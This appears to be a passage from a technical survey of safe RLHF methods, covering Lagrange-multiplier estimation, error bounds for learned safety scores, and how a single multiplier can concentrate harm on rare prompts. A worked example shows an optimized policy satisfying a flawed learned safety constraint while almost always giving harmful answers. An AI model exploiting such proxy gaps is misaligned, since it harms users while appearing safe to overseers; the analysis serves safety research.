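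The multiplier update estimates cost by asking several people whether a response is unsafe and applying the inverse of σ to the fraction who say yes. If each person says yes with probability 0.98, all ten people in a group say yes 82% of the time, which makes the estimated cost infinite. In the experiments, Du and colleagues mostly kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. They also tested an adaptive version that started from the λ = 2 model and used a released cost model instead of people. It improved the results considerably in less than an hour on four GPUs. The fixed and adaptive versions both beat all the other methods tested on TruthfulQA, but a model trained with Safe RLHF did better than either on PKU-SafeRLHF. The fixed-λ runs support the DPO objective but do not test the primal-dual theorem.

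*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats conversations that can continue for many turns as a discounted constrained MDP. Its method needs no reward model, and the paper claims global convergence with polynomial rates in the number of policy updates, the trajectory length and the number of preference queries. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also requires every policy run during training to satisfy the constraints, including the slightly altered policies used only to collect feedback.

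### Errors in the learned scores

A model can satisfy the learned constraint and violate the true one. Huang and colleagues bound the difference. Let ε_g be the root mean square error of the learned safety score on the reference model's responses, after subtracting the average error for each prompt. The trained model π̂ can then miss the required safety improvement over the reference model by at most

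ε_g ( 1 + √( E_{π_ref}[ (π̂/π_ref)² ] ) ).

The square root is at least e^{k/2} when the KL divergence from the reference model is k. At k = 10 it is at least 148, so an error of 0.1 on the reference model's responses could become an error of 14.8 or more in the guarantee.

An example shows that this growth can actually occur. Suppose the reference model gives a safe refusal 99.9% of the time and a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. The refusal has reward 0 and safety 1, and the harmful answer has reward 1 and safety 0, but the learned safety model gives both a score of 1. Its root mean square error is only 0.03. With β = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.7, the learned constraint is always satisfied, so the multiplier stays at 0 and the optimal policy almost always gives the harmful answer. True expected safety falls by 0.999, close to the 1.03 that the bound allows. Further optimization does not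 help, because the policy is already optimal for the learned scores. More comparisons might help, but only about one in 500 pairs sampled from the reference model would contain the harmful answer.

Huang and colleagues' bound on the reward also requires the truly optimal policy to be feasible under the learned scores. Du and colleagues call this condition hard to verify. The proof of the safety bound does not use it.

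Experiments can miss such errors when they measure safety with the same cost model used in training, as Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both did. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare responses, which is a more independent test, and again found that larger multipliers made the models safer but less helpful.

### Harm on individual prompts

Even with perfect scores, the constraint limits only the average cost over prompts and responses. If costs lie between −10 and 10, the average can be about −1 even when 90% of responses are slightly harmful, as long as the other 10% score −10. Replacing the score with a 0/1 harm label would turn the average into a harm rate, but the harmful responses could still be concentrated on a few prompts.

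The optimal policy may even produce this kind of concentration, because a single multiplier applies the same trade-off between reward and safety to every prompt. Suppose λ* = 1 and, on one rare prompt, a harmful response earns 3 more in reward than a refusal and scores 2 less in safety. Its combined score is then higher by 1, and at β = 0.05 the closed form multiplies its odds relative to the refusal by e²⁰, or about 500 million. Unless the reference model almost never produces the harmful response, the optimal policy gives it nearly every time on that prompt and compensates with safer responses on other prompts.

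*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises a separate problem with Safe RLHF, which has no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. A high-confidence test of the average would address that, but it would not detect rare prompts that elicit harmful responses. Finding those prompts requires separate tests, such as deliberate attacks like the ones Dai and colleagues used to extend their training data.
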